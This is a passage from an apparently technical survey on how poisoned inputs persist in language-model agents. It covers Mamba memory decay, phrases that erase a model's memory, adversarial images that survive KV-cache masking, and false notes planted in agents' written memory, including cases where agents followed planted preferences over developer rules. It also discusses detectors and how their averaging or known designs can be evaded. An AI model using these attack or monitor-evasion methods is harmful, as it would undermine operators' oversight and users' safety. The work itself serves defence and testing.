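The limit also applies only to false observations drawn the same way as those in the test. The overseer should separately report the longest recovery time among observations found by an optimiser. The true worst case is at least that long.

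## Testing language models with a fixed-size memory

Language models suit paired tests because an overseer can give two copies the same text. Some also have a memory much like that of the recurrent agents described so far. A state-space language model, such as Mamba, compresses everything it has read into a fixed number of values and updates them with each token (a word or part of a word). A transformer instead stores separate entries for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.

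### Each token sets the rate of forgetting

Each layer of Mamba updates its memory by the rule

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

Here h(t) is the layer's memory state and x(t) is its input for the current token. A(t) determines how much of the old memory stays, and B(t) determines how the new input enters. Each value in the memory decays separately and keeps the fraction

exp(−λ Δ(t))

Training fixes the decay rate λ, while the layer computes the step size Δ(t) from the current input. Both are positive. For λ = 1, the fractions are as follows.

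| Step size | Fraction kept per token | Tokens until less than 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 4,606 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1 |

In Mamba, an input can directly set the rate of forgetting, whereas a reservoir's recurrent weights never change and a strong input can speed up forgetting only as a side effect. This lets Mamba keep a name in memory while it reads filler words, but also gives an attacker control over what the model keeps.

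An LSTM's forget gate depends partly on the network's previous output, whereas Mamba's step size depends only on the layer's input. If two copies of a layer receive the same inputs after a poisoned observation, a difference in one memory value therefore shrinks by exactly

exp(−λ (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(k)))

after k tokens. An overseer who logs the step sizes can calculate how much contamination remains in that layer. In a full model, this works only for the first layer, and only after the poisoned token has left a short window of recent inputs that Mamba also stores. Higher layers receive the outputs of lower ones, which may still differ, so the overseer has to compare their memories directly.

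### Stability without a deadline

Several proofs show that Mamba's memory is stable, but none guarantees that a poisoned observation fades by a given time. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) showed that small differences between the memories of two runs do not grow when both runs use the same step sizes. This result allows a Lyapunov exponent of zero, as in a memory that never changes, so the differences need not shrink. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the memory stays bounded and that the effect of small input changes grows at most linearly with the length of the text.

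In *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, Humphries and Midgley (2026) give a bound that no longer grows with input length. They compare step sizes by their ratio, because a token with a tiny step size barely changes the memory in either run. The gap between the two runs then stays below a fixed limit, even if an attacker slightly alters every input. Once the inputs agree again, the gap shrinks because each step multiplies it by the fraction of memory kept.

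That product can shrink extremely slowly. Humphries and Midgley trained a small Mamba model on one day of stock-market orders, and the smallest step size they could guarantee was about 10⁻²¹. With λ = 1, the resulting limit on recovery time would be more than 10²¹ tokens. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, calls this problem "freezing time". When the step size is near zero, the model keeps its old memory and takes in almost nothing new. Forgetting becomes exponential only if the model cannot keep the step size near zero over long stretches.

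A designer can prevent freezing by setting a minimum step size. Humphries and Midgley trained a second model with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. Its slowest decay rate was 0.912, so any difference in a layer's memory must fall below 1% within 5,050 tokens of identical input to that layer. Their upper limits on how far an altered input can change a layer's output were much less precise, at 300,000 to 3 million times the largest effect a search found. They did not certify a released language model, and their proof does not cover the newer Mamba-3, which uses complex numbers in its memory update.

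A guarantee is easier to obtain when the recurrent weights are fixed. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments and penalised it when the norm of its weight matrix (here the largest row sum of absolute values) exceeded 1. The share of decisions that provably could not change under small alterations to the input rose from 41% to 59%. Thapliyal calls a norm of 1 the exact threshold for certification, but this is too strict, because the two-unit memory in which an error grew 39-fold has a norm of 10.9 and its errors still stay bounded. Thapliyal leaves nonlinear state-space models to future work.

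### How long trained models keep old text

Some parts of a trained model forget almost nothing. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined Mamba-2, which groups its memory values into "heads" and multiplies all the values in a head by the same fraction at each token. In one layer, three of the eight heads they plotted still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the contribution would take more than 12 million tokens to fall to 1%.

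The models failed to recall a five-digit number from texts longer than 16,000 tokens, even when it had appeared recently. Chen and colleagues attribute this to interference, meaning that the memory held so many old tokens that the model could no longer tell them apart. When they made the model forget slightly faster, without retraining it, its predictions on long texts improved. An overseer therefore cannot conclude that a false statement has left the memory just because the model fails to repeat it.

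Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 learns to forget only if its training texts are long enough to overload its memory. The required length grows in proportion to the size of the memory. With training texts of only 512 tokens, further training made the model better at recall within that length but worse beyond it. Training length can therefore affect how long a poisoned observation stays in memory, even if developers chose that length without considering security.

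*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) tests what the memory still holds by training a second network to reconstruct the text from it. For a model with 130 million parameters, the reconstruction scored 98.6 out of 100 on texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 on 128 and 66.6 on 256. The paper reports that tokens at the start of a text were missing up to six times as often as those at the end, although one of its figure captions states the opposite. In news articles, the reconstruction omitted 50.8% of numbers, and 22.7% with a model ten times as large. A number might therefore disappear from an agent's memory sooner than a false name, whether it is a false number or the spending limit in the agent's instructions.

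### Phrases that make a model lose earlier text

If a token causes a large step size, the model discards most of its old memory at once. The effect multiplies over several such tokens in a row. If the model keeps at most 30% of its existing memory at each token, less than 0.1% of the original memory remains after six.

In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested whether short phrases can do this to real models. They collected 120 abstracts of recent research papers and wrote two true-or-false questions about each. In the main test, the model read one abstract, then one of seven phrases, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions. The control condition omitted the phrase.

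The score corrects for guessing by giving 0 for 50% correct answers or fewer and 1 for 100%, so 75% correct would score 0.5. The table gives results for six models. In the last two rows, the prompt also included a reminder of the first abstract just before the questions.

| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Lowest score with a phrase | Highest score with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State-space | 0.242 | 0.017 | 0.200 |
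| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | State-space | 0.117 | 0.058 | 0.267 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683 | 1.000 |

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average. The drop in correct answers was smaller, because Mamba got only about 62% right to begin with and fell to 51% with the worst phrase. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all versions of the prompt, five of the seven phrases significantly reduced accuracy, by 5 to 8 percentage points each.

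Whether Mamba's design causes the effect is less certain. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it scored near chance without any phrase, so its score could barely fall. SmolLM3's score had much more room to fall and barely did, but its developers had also trained it to follow instructions, which Mamba's had not. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size that would allow a fair comparison. They also tested whether Mamba was simply following an instruction to forget. A phrase saying that the model's information was safe lowered its score by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a similar phrase about deleting the information, so following instructions explains at most part of the effect.

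Some of the information seems to have survived, although Le Mercier and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible. When they added the reminder before the questions, the average score after a phrase rose from 0.09 to 0.17, while the score without a phrase rose only from 0.242 to 0.275. The reminder gave the abstract's title but none of its content, so it could only have helped the model use what was still in memory.

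They also report that the phrases did more damage when they caused larger activations in the middle layers. In layer 29, the correlation between activation size and score was −0.97. This figure does not fit their final scores. For prompts with a reminder, those scores give a correlation of only about −0.1, because one phrase caused the largest activations but did little damage. A fault in reading the answers, which the paper describes and corrects for, can make that phrase appear to score zero. Entering zero for it brings the correlation back to −0.97.

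Mamba-2 gave mixed results with the seven phrases, some of which raised its score. In a wider search, 37 of 95 phrases brought its score to zero. Here too, that required only a small drop, from about 56% correct to 50% or less.

### Hybrid models

Hybrids combine state-space layers with transformer attention layers, which can look up earlier tokens directly. Seven of every eight layers in Jamba are Mamba layers, but the remaining attention layers seem to be enough to protect it against the seven phrases. Jamba's score did fall to zero when the input contained a special control token. Pythia's did too, and it has no recurrent memory, so the failure is poor evidence of a weakness in state-space memory.

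Nemotron has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Six of the phrases left its score the same or higher, and one lowered it from 0.892 to 0.683. That phrase had no effect on Mamba's score when the prompt included the reminder, so a phrase that is harmless to one model may harm another.

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text meant to make a model carry out a different task. Adding a memory-disrupting prefix raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 in Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Jamba's score changed the most, but the prefix also contained misleading instructions, so the test does not isolate the effect on memory.

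### Lost content and lingering content

A phrase of this kind can remove what the model had stored in memory, and it can also leave its own content there. The benchmark measured only the loss, by asking about the earlier abstract roughly 1,600 tokens later. It doesn't show how long the phrase's own content stayed in memory.

A phrase that fades quickly can still do lasting harm by erasing what the agent had stored. Suppose an agent stores the instruction "never send files outside the company" in a memory value that normally keeps 0.999 of its content per token. Six tokens that each keep only 0.3 reduce the instruction to 0.07% of its strength, and it stays lost unless somebody repeats it.

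The usual recovery time can be misleading here, because the clean twin still holds the instruction after the attack but forgets it at the normal rate. After about 4,600 more tokens, the twin has lost the instruction too, and the two memories differ by less than 1% of the instruction's original strength. An overseer who compared only the memories would report a recovery, although neither copy could be relied on to follow the instruction. The overseer should therefore run a delayed-cue test with a request that the instruction forbids, and check whether the clean twin still refuses.

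The overseer can separate the two effects with two comparisons. In the first, two copies read different instructions, then the same phrase and the same later text. Any remaining difference between them shows how much of the instructions survived. In the second, two copies start with an empty memory, and one reads the phrase while the other reads neutral text of the same length. Any remaining difference comes from the phrase's own content, since there was no earlier content to lose.

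Fast forgetting removes old poison quickly, but it also lets new poison erase instructions and restrictions. A minimum step size limits how long poison can stay, and a maximum limits how much a short phrase can erase. In Humphries and Midgley's model with both limits, at least 58% of the slowest-decaying memory value remains after six tokens, but the fastest-decaying value could fall to 0.003% of its original content. Important instructions would therefore have to be stored in the slow-decaying values, where poison also lasts longest and a long enough attack could still erase them.

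### Detecting the attack as it happens

A monitor can track how quickly the model forgets. In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) measured the largest fraction that any memory value keeps at each token. In one experiment, attacks lowered the average fraction from 0.98 to 0.32 and the model's accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%. A detector using all 24 layers reached an F1 score of 0.961, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The score fell to 0.842 against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

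Bonetto proves that the detector catches every attack that lowers this fraction far enough, but only assumes that all memory-erasing attacks lower it that far. An attack could erase most of the memory but leave one slow value untouched, which would keep the largest fraction high. Averaging over time can also hide an attack. If the fraction kept is 0.99 at 99 tokens and 0.01 at one token, the average is 0.98, but less than 0.4% of the old memory remains. A monitor should multiply the fractions across tokens, separately for each memory value.

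The paper's estimates of memory length also call for caution. Bonetto gives an upper limit of 1.17 million tokens when the fraction is 0.98, whereas tests showed 1,000 or fewer, and attributes the gap to a loose bound. But the paper's formula gives only about 600 tokens with the tolerance of 0.00001 that the paper uses elsewhere.

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built CLASP, a detector for companies that use language models to screen job applications. It reads each document before the main model does, so it can stop a malicious phrase before the main model loses any memory. A separate Mamba model processes the text, and a set of decision trees uses the activations in Mamba's layers to label each token as malicious or harmless. The detector runs at about 1,000 tokens per second and needs less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

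The researchers used three versions of each of 2,483 résumés: the original, a copy with one or two malicious phrases from a set of 15, and a copy with harmless phrases in the same places.

| Test | F1 for whole résumés |
|---|---|
| Phrases seen in training, new résumés | 99.3% |
| One phrase left out of training | 96.9% |
| A whole group of similar phrases left out, average | 91.6% |
| The same, worst group | 82.2% |

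The detector's F1 score for individual tokens was 95.9% on phrases seen in training. Some errors are unavoidable because it classifies each token without using the neighbouring tokens, and the first word of a malicious phrase may be ordinary.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than these scores suggest, because a third of the test résumés contained an attack. In the worst group, CLASP flagged about 9% of the attack-free résumés. At that rate, if only one résumé in a hundred contained an attack, CLASP would raise about eleven false alarms for every attack it caught. Semicolons, dashes and the word "I" were common triggers of false alarms, so the detector could disadvantage some applicants because of their writing style. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flagged document.

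The tests of CLASP used only résumés and did not include attackers who try to evade it. At least one of its 15 malicious phrases had no significant effect on Mamba in the benchmark, so an alarm means only that the text resembles a known attack. To find out whether a model would lose anything from its memory, the overseer still has to run the model with and without the phrase and test what it remembers.

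## Testing language-model agents with cached or written memory

A transformer stores a separate entry for every token, so it can add new content without overwriting old content. Many agents also save notes that outlast the conversation. A poisoned observation can stay intact for as long as its entry or note exists, so the overseer's main problem is to find out when the agent will use it.

### How a transformer agent carries old input forward

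In each attention layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every token and stores them in the KV cache. For each new token it also computes a query, compares the query with all the stored keys, and takes a weighted average of the stored values. The values whose keys match the query best get the most weight. The update rule therefore only adds to the memory state:

x(t) = x(t−1) ∪ {(k(t), v(t))}

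A false entry stays exactly as it was, however much text follows, and only its weight changes. Suppose the cache holds n other entries with a matching score of 0, and the false entry has a score of d. Its weight is then

e^d / (e^d + n)

Suppose a false entry's attention score is d higher than the scores of 10,000 other entries, which are all equal. Under softmax attention, the false entry receives 0.01% of the total weight when d = 0 and 69% when d = 10. Because the score depends on the current query, a false entry can have almost no effect for thousands of tokens and then largely determine the answer to a question that matches it.

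The model also copies old input into newer entries. Above the first layer, a token's key and value depend on the earlier tokens it attended to in the layers below, so the cached entries for an answer about an image contain traces of the image. The model's replies and an agent's actions also become input for later steps. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the context of a tool-using agent at each round as the previous context plus the latest tool call and its result. An agent with written memory repeats a larger loop, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Storage to Steering* as reading memory, planning, acting and writing to memory again.

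A transformer agent is recurrent in this sense, but an old error need not shrink as it passes through the loop, because a copy can be as strong as the original. In the T-maze, such an agent could look up its first observation just as well after 100 steps as after ten, whether the observation was true or false.

### Influence that outlasts the input

Long conversations use a lot of computer memory, so some systems remove old inputs from the cache. They often keep the entries computed for later tokens while those inputs were still visible, because recomputing them takes time and can reduce accuracy. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attack can survive this removal.

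The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. The model answered a question about the photograph, then several unrelated questions, and finally a trigger question, such as which stock to buy. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to the trigger question and had not mentioned that answer earlier. Just before the trigger question, the researchers masked the image so that no later token could attend to it, but left the rest of the cache unchanged.

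Ordinary adversarial images, which attackers optimise on the assumption that they will stay visible, had a 0% success rate after masking. Images that the researchers optimised to work after removal succeeded in about 80 to 90% of tests for two targets, a stock and a political party, and in about 40 to 60% for two others, a car and a phone. The stock and party tests used photographs of landmarks and the other two used everyday scenes, so the gap could be due to the images as much as the targets. These attacks also worked when the researchers masked the image straight after the model's first answer, so a single exposure was enough to affect the whole conversation.

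The attacks almost always succeeded in short conversations, but their success rate fell as conversations grew longer, to about 20% for the phone attack in the longest ones. The rate of decline depended on the attack. Dobre and colleagues optimised some images on conversations with up to 6 unrelated turns and others on conversations with up to 12. After 100 turns, the stock attack still worked for 50% of the images in the 6-turn group and 85% in the 12-turn group, counting the best of three attempts per image. The averages over all attempts were 23% and 42%. An overseer therefore can't use how quickly one attack fades to set an upper limit on how long others last.

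A short attention window guarantees that an agent will forget a poisoned observation only if the agent recomputes its whole state from the inputs inside the window. In Gemma-4-12B, 40 of the 48 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, yet the attack succeeded in 73% of conversations after six unrelated turns. The influence could have travelled through the eight layers without a window, or from one window to the next through the cached entries in between.

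### Swapping the cache

The altered image might also have worked through the text, by changing the model's early replies in ways that steered its last one. Dobre and colleagues separated the two explanations with a cache-swap test, a form of paired run that keeps the text fixed and changes only the cache:

1. Hold a conversation with the altered image and save the text.
2. Process the same text again with the original image. This gives two caches for identical text.
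3. Build a combined cache, taking the entries for the first turn from one and those for the later turns from the other.
4. Mask the image and ask the trigger question.

They then repeated the procedure with the text of a conversation about the original image. The table gives the success rates for images the researchers optimised for late masking (just before the trigger question) and for early masking (right after the first answer).

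| Text from a conversation with | Cache for the first turn | Cache for later turns | Late-masking image | Early-masking image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered | Altered | 100% | 100% |
| Altered image | Altered | Original | 7% | 76% |
| Altered image | Original | Altered | 20% | 0% |
| Altered image | Original | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original image | Altered | Altered | 57% | 92% |
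| Original image | Altered | Original | 0% | 32% |
| Original image | Original | Altered | 10% | 0% |
| Original image | Original | Original | 0% | 0% |

A contaminated cache often produced the attacker's answer even when every word of the text came from a clean conversation, but the text alone never did. This is strong evidence that the cache carried the effect. An overseer who read only the transcript would have found no sign of the contamination.

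Where the effect was stored depended on the attack. With early masking, most of it was in the entries for the first turn. With late masking, it was spread over the whole conversation, and neither part alone was enough in most cases. The fall from 100% to 57% may not mean that the text contributed, because the researchers included only cases in which the original attack had worked, and some of those successes may have depended on chance features of one conversation.

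### Summaries that keep their cache

When a conversation gets too long, some agents write a summary and discard everything before it. The summary's cache entries, if the system keeps them, still contain traces of what the model attended to while writing it. Dobre and colleagues tested this by letting later tokens attend only to the system prompt, the summary and whatever followed it. They counted an attack as failed if the attacker's answer appeared in the summary or in any earlier reply.

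When the image stayed visible until the summary was complete, the attack succeeded in 89% of conversations on average. The success rate fell from 96% immediately after the summary to 78% four turns later. When the image was masked after the first answer, so that the model couldn't see it while writing the summary, the attack still succeeded in 70% of conversations on average. These averages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers optimised three images for each case and reported results from the same conversations they used to pick the best one. They did not test agents that reread only the summary's text in a new session.

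To look for the contamination inside the model, they also compared its activations just before the answer to the trigger question with those from the same conversation about the original image. They averaged the differences over many images to get a single direction, then scored each remaining image by how far its difference pointed in that direction. The score separated successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95 in conversations of 2,800 to 12,800 tokens, and it was no less accurate in the longer ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. A monitor could not compute this score for a running agent, because it requires the original image. The researchers tested the score only on the stock attack, and they have not yet checked whether pushing the activations back along this direction would prevent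 the answer.

All of these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Dobre and colleagues did not test their images on models whose weights the attacker lacks. The results apply most directly to models that anyone can download and to systems that keep cache entries after removing the input they came from.

### Writing, retrieving and using a false note

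A false note affects an agent only if the agent writes it, later retrieves it and then acts on it. The probability of an effect is therefore

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues measured these three stages separately in their study of false memories about users. For retrieval and use, they put the false memories into the store themselves so that they could fully test even models that rarely wrote them. The table shows the results for agents that carry out tasks while a separate program manages their memory.

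| Model | Written | Retrieved, related task | Used, related task | Retrieved, unrelated task | Used, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

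Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker intended in 60 to 89% of evaluations when the task was related to the memory, and in 6 to 17% when it was unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the lowest overall risk, about 3% for related tasks, almost entirely because it seldom wrote the false memory. An overseer who measured only the overall risk would miss that the model acts on a retrieved false memory more than half the time.

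The figures also suggest that a false note can stay in memory for many tasks before it visibly affects the agent. At GPT-5.5's rates, a stored note would have a 1.7% chance (0.13 × 0.13) of affecting an unrelated task. If the tasks are independent, the agent would have a 71% chance of completing 20 unrelated tasks without any visible effect. On the next related task, the note would have a 76% chance (0.96 × 0.79) of affecting the agent's actions.

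Retrieval also depends on the agent's design. Some assistants put every stored memory into the context of every conversation, so retrieval never fails. The software around the model also affects what the model stores. GPT-5.5 stored almost every false memory in a setup modelled on its own product, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Testing the model alone therefore cannot replace testing the complete agent.

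### Showing that the note is the cause

Xu and colleagues had an agent store a rule about which tools to use, cleared the whole conversation, and then gave the agent a harmless task, so that they could attribute any change in behaviour to written memory. For comparison, they ran the task with an empty memory and with a memory that held only harmless notes. They tested three models in two software frameworks, with 36 tools in each.

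The false rule changed the agent's choice of tool in 97 to 100% of tests and the order of its steps in 53 to 69%. Neither control produced any change. The rule still affected tool choice in every test after more than 30 rounds. This is expected because nobody changes the note and the agent keeps rereading it, so a longer test would probably add little. Adding competing notes is a more informative test. When the researchers added 100 harmless ones, the rule still determined the choice of tool in 92 to 100% of tests.

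After being corrected in conversation, the agent relapsed in every test, because the correction left the stored rule in place and the agent retrieved it again on a later task. Good behavior on the next task after a correction therefore does not show that the contamination is gone.

Some safeguards acted on only one stage. When the agent summarised conversations before storing them, the share of rules that reached the memory fell from 97–100% to 61–64%, but every rule that reached it still changed the agent's behaviour. Another safeguard stored the developer's rules apart from the user's preferences and told the agent that the developer's rules always take priority. This reduced the effect to 3–8% in three of the six combinations of model and framework, but the effect remained at 58%, 64% and 100% in the others. In many of these failures, the agent had retrieved both the genuine rule and the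 false preference, and followed the preference.

### Influence after other work

An agent's memory may change as the agent does other work, even if nobody tries to clean it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemHarmBench* with the programming agent Claude Code, running on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent once read a planted rule that told it to rank a particular option first. The researchers saved its memory after zero, two and four unrelated work sessions, then gave the agent the same ranking task with each saved copy. This is a delayed-cue test, with distance measured in sessions instead of steps.

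Among the agents that had stored the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell over the four sessions from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each model, nine cases showed the effect immediately but not after four sessions, and three showed it only after four sessions. The net loss of six cases was 5 percentage points of all those tested, which implies about 120 cases per model.

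Because some effects appeared late, an overseer who tests an agent once and finds nothing cannot assume that later tests would find nothing too. The cause of these late effects is less clear. The intervening work may have changed the agent's notes so that the rule was easier to find or apply. But language-model agents also vary from run to run, so repeating the ranking task from each saved memory would help to rule out chance.

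Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test of 288 cases on two agent systems with the same two models. When an agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in a new session in 59 to 76% of cases. In 56% of cases, averaged over the four combinations of system and model, it followed the rule while completing its task and showing no unusual behaviour. A monitor that looks for failed tasks or erratic actions would miss these cases. The test is weak evidence of how often agents store such rules in practice, because the first session included an explicit request to adopt a working convention and a follow-up if the agent did not.

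Inspecting the notes can also miss a planted preference. In a test with images on web pages, six agents followed the preference even though a check of their memory had found no stored rule. The same happened with six agents that read the preference as text. The check may have missed a reworded rule, or the agents may have kept the information somewhere else. A few cases may also be due to chance, since 2.5% of agents that saw a clean image made the same choice. An overseer should therefore test behaviour even when a search of the memory finds nothing.

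### Preferences, personas and false facts

How long an agent keeps following false content depends partly on the kind of content. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gave Llama-3.1-8B four kinds, added unrelated turns of conversation, and tested the model again. A second language model judged whether each answer reflected the injected content.

| Content | Affected at the start | Affected after ten turns | 95% interval after ten turns |
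|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Persona, such as a way of signing off | 90% | 10% | 2–40% |
| False fact | 0% | 0% | 0–28% |

Each row comes from only ten runs, so the true figure for preferences after ten turns could be as low as 72%. The drop for the persona is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The test was also short, at ten turns.

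Wang suggests that the model can reject a false fact, such as the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, by checking it against what it learned in training, but cannot check a user's preferred programming language this way. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini corrected the false facts, but two versions of Qwen2.5-coder kept repeating them throughout a 20-turn test. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model will correct itself.

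Wang's paper withdraws several significance tests, one of them because the saved data do not reproduce it, and the half-lives it had once reported for contamination under different remedies. It does not withdraw the figures in the table. The paper also shows that a keyword search can easily mistake a clean answer for a contaminated one. The search flagged the answer "not Lyon, but Paris" because it contained "Lyon", and on factual questions it flagged 83% of the cases that the judging model considered clean.

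In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) found similar differences between models when the false facts were in written memory. They compared an agent's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after adding false information to its notes.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Machine learning | Networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.7% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
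| Gemma2-9B | 8.6% | 4.5% | 10.2% |
| Phi3-14B | 34.5% | 17.3% | 18.4% |

The percentages count every changed answer, including any that changed by chance or moved to an option the false note did not support. They are consistent with the idea that knowledge protects a model, since GPT-5.4 Mini answered at least 98% of these questions correctly with clean notes. But knowing a fact does not guarantee that a model will use it instead of a note. Phi3-14B had answered 94.5% of the machine-learning questions correctly and still changed 17.3% of its answers.

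These results are a reason to test several kinds of content separately. An overseer who tested only false facts about capitals might conclude that an agent recovers at once, even though the same agent would follow a false preference for as long as it could read that preference.

### Copies that agents pass to each other

When agents share information, a false claim can return to an agent from outside after it has left that agent's memory. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of six agents. One promoted a false claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. Each agent kept a private summary of what it had learned, exchanged messages with the others and searched a small simulated web. An agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the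 next round.

The researchers removed the promoter after the fifth round but left its articles and the agents' memories in place, and the remaining agents continued to the tenth round. The share of agents that accepted the claim changed by at most 0.8 percentage points across four levels of plausibility and two models. With Qwen3-8B, 95.5% of agents accepted the most plausible claims both before and after the removal. When the researchers asked the same model about the claims without messages, articles or memory, it accepted only 4.1%.

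In the experiment, the last false message came in round five, but the agents went on receiving false evidence, some of which they had written themselves, so the end of an attack may be hard to define. The experiment does not show that private memory alone would have preserved the belief, because the agents kept finding the promoter's articles, and even a correct reasoner who trusted those articles would have had no reason to change its mind. Sending every agent a correction reduced the share that believed the claim to 27.8%, compared with 84.4% without one.

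An error can also spread along a chain of agents. When Wang tested four agents working in sequence, the share of contaminated outputs rose from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the last. An agent that has recovered may pick up the error again from one that has not, so the overseer has to compare the poisoned and clean runs of the whole group, including shared files and web pages.

### Effects that seem to fade

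An agent can stop acting on a poisoned input while the input is still in its context. Zhou and colleagues gave agents a tool whose description contained a planted instruction to use the tool whenever a certain kind of text appeared. Each task lasted 20 rounds, and the text appeared once per run. They varied the round in which it appeared and did 20 runs for each round.

Most of the models followed the instruction less and less as the task went on. Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in the early rounds but soon almost never did. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B did not follow it even at the start. An overseer could easily conclude from these results that a long conversation makes the instruction harmless.

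The researchers then started the agent's reasoning with a short phrase that mentioned the relevant text, and changed nothing else. Qwen-2.5-7B now followed the planted instruction in about 90% of runs, in both early and late rounds. The instruction had been in the cache all along, but the model had not linked it to the current text. In terms of the attention formula, the new phrase probably gave the model a query that matched the instruction's cached entry.

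The researchers wrote this phrase into the agent's reasoning themselves, which no ordinary user would do. But they also found inputs that led agents to produce such phrases on their own, so the effect does not depend on direct access to the reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues measure an attack's persistence by its lowest success rate in any round where the relevant text appears. That suits an attacker who needs the attack to work every time. The highest rate is more useful to an overseer, because a single bad action may cause harm. Even if an agent ignores the instruction in all 20 runs at a given round, the 95% upper limit on the true rate at which it follows the instruction is still about 14%.

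A delayed-cue test for a language-model agent should include several cues, ranging from a task only loosely related to the poisoned input to one that mentions its subject outright. The clean copy of the agent needs the same cues, since an obvious enough cue could change any agent's behaviour. If only the poisoned copy changes its behaviour, it has not recovered, however long it had been acting normally.

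## Clearing a contaminated memory and checking the result

If an agent does not recover on its own, someone has to clear its memory, and most methods that remove false memories also remove some true ones. The best method depends mainly on where the contamination is stored and how soon the agent has to act.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Whatever the network forgets by itself | Time without important actions | The memory has several stable states, or a decision comes too soon |
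| Strong neutral inputs | Differences in every neuron they push hard enough | Nearly all earlier memory | Some neurons don't receive them, or a filter clips them |
| Resetting the state | Everything in the network's memory | All useful memory | The environment or a saved note brings the error back |
| Rollback and replay | Everything since the saved state | Computing time | The saved state is already contaminated, or past actions can't be undone |
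| Recomputing the cache | Traces in cached entries | Computing time, sometimes accuracy | The remaining text carries the poison |
| Deleting notes and everything derived from them | All copies the system can trace | Useful notes that drew on the false one | The system has lost track of some copies |

### Waiting or resetting

The memory of the 100-unit tanh network with q = 0.9 is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of its clean twin's 73 steps after the poisoning ends. If a robot with this network can stand still or leave its decisions to a person for those 73 steps, waiting is enough. Standing still also prevents the robot's own actions from changing what it observes, which the bound requires. But if the robot must make its next decision at step 5, the bound is too loose to help, because the two memories could still be 20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8 apart.

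Resetting the memory to zero does not restore the clean twin's memory either. The twin's memory can be up to 10 away from zero, so recovery is guaranteed only within 66 steps of a reset, seven fewer than with waiting. But a reset does remove the attacker's influence on the difference between the two memories. At step 5, an agent that waited may still be acting on a false observation, whereas a reset agent only lacks what it knew before.

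A reset is therefore better when the agent can decide well from its last five observations, or when acting without information is safer than acting on false information. In the T-maze, an agent given a false first observation always turns the wrong way, while a reset agent guesses and is right half the time.

Resetting a recurrent memory to zero can leave it in an unstable state. In the neuron x(t) = tanh(2x(t−1) + u(t)), zero lies exactly between the two stable states, so even a tiny amount of noise after a reset can decide which fact the memory holds. The operator should follow the reset with a true observation strong enough to set the memory.

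### Clearing the memory with strong inputs

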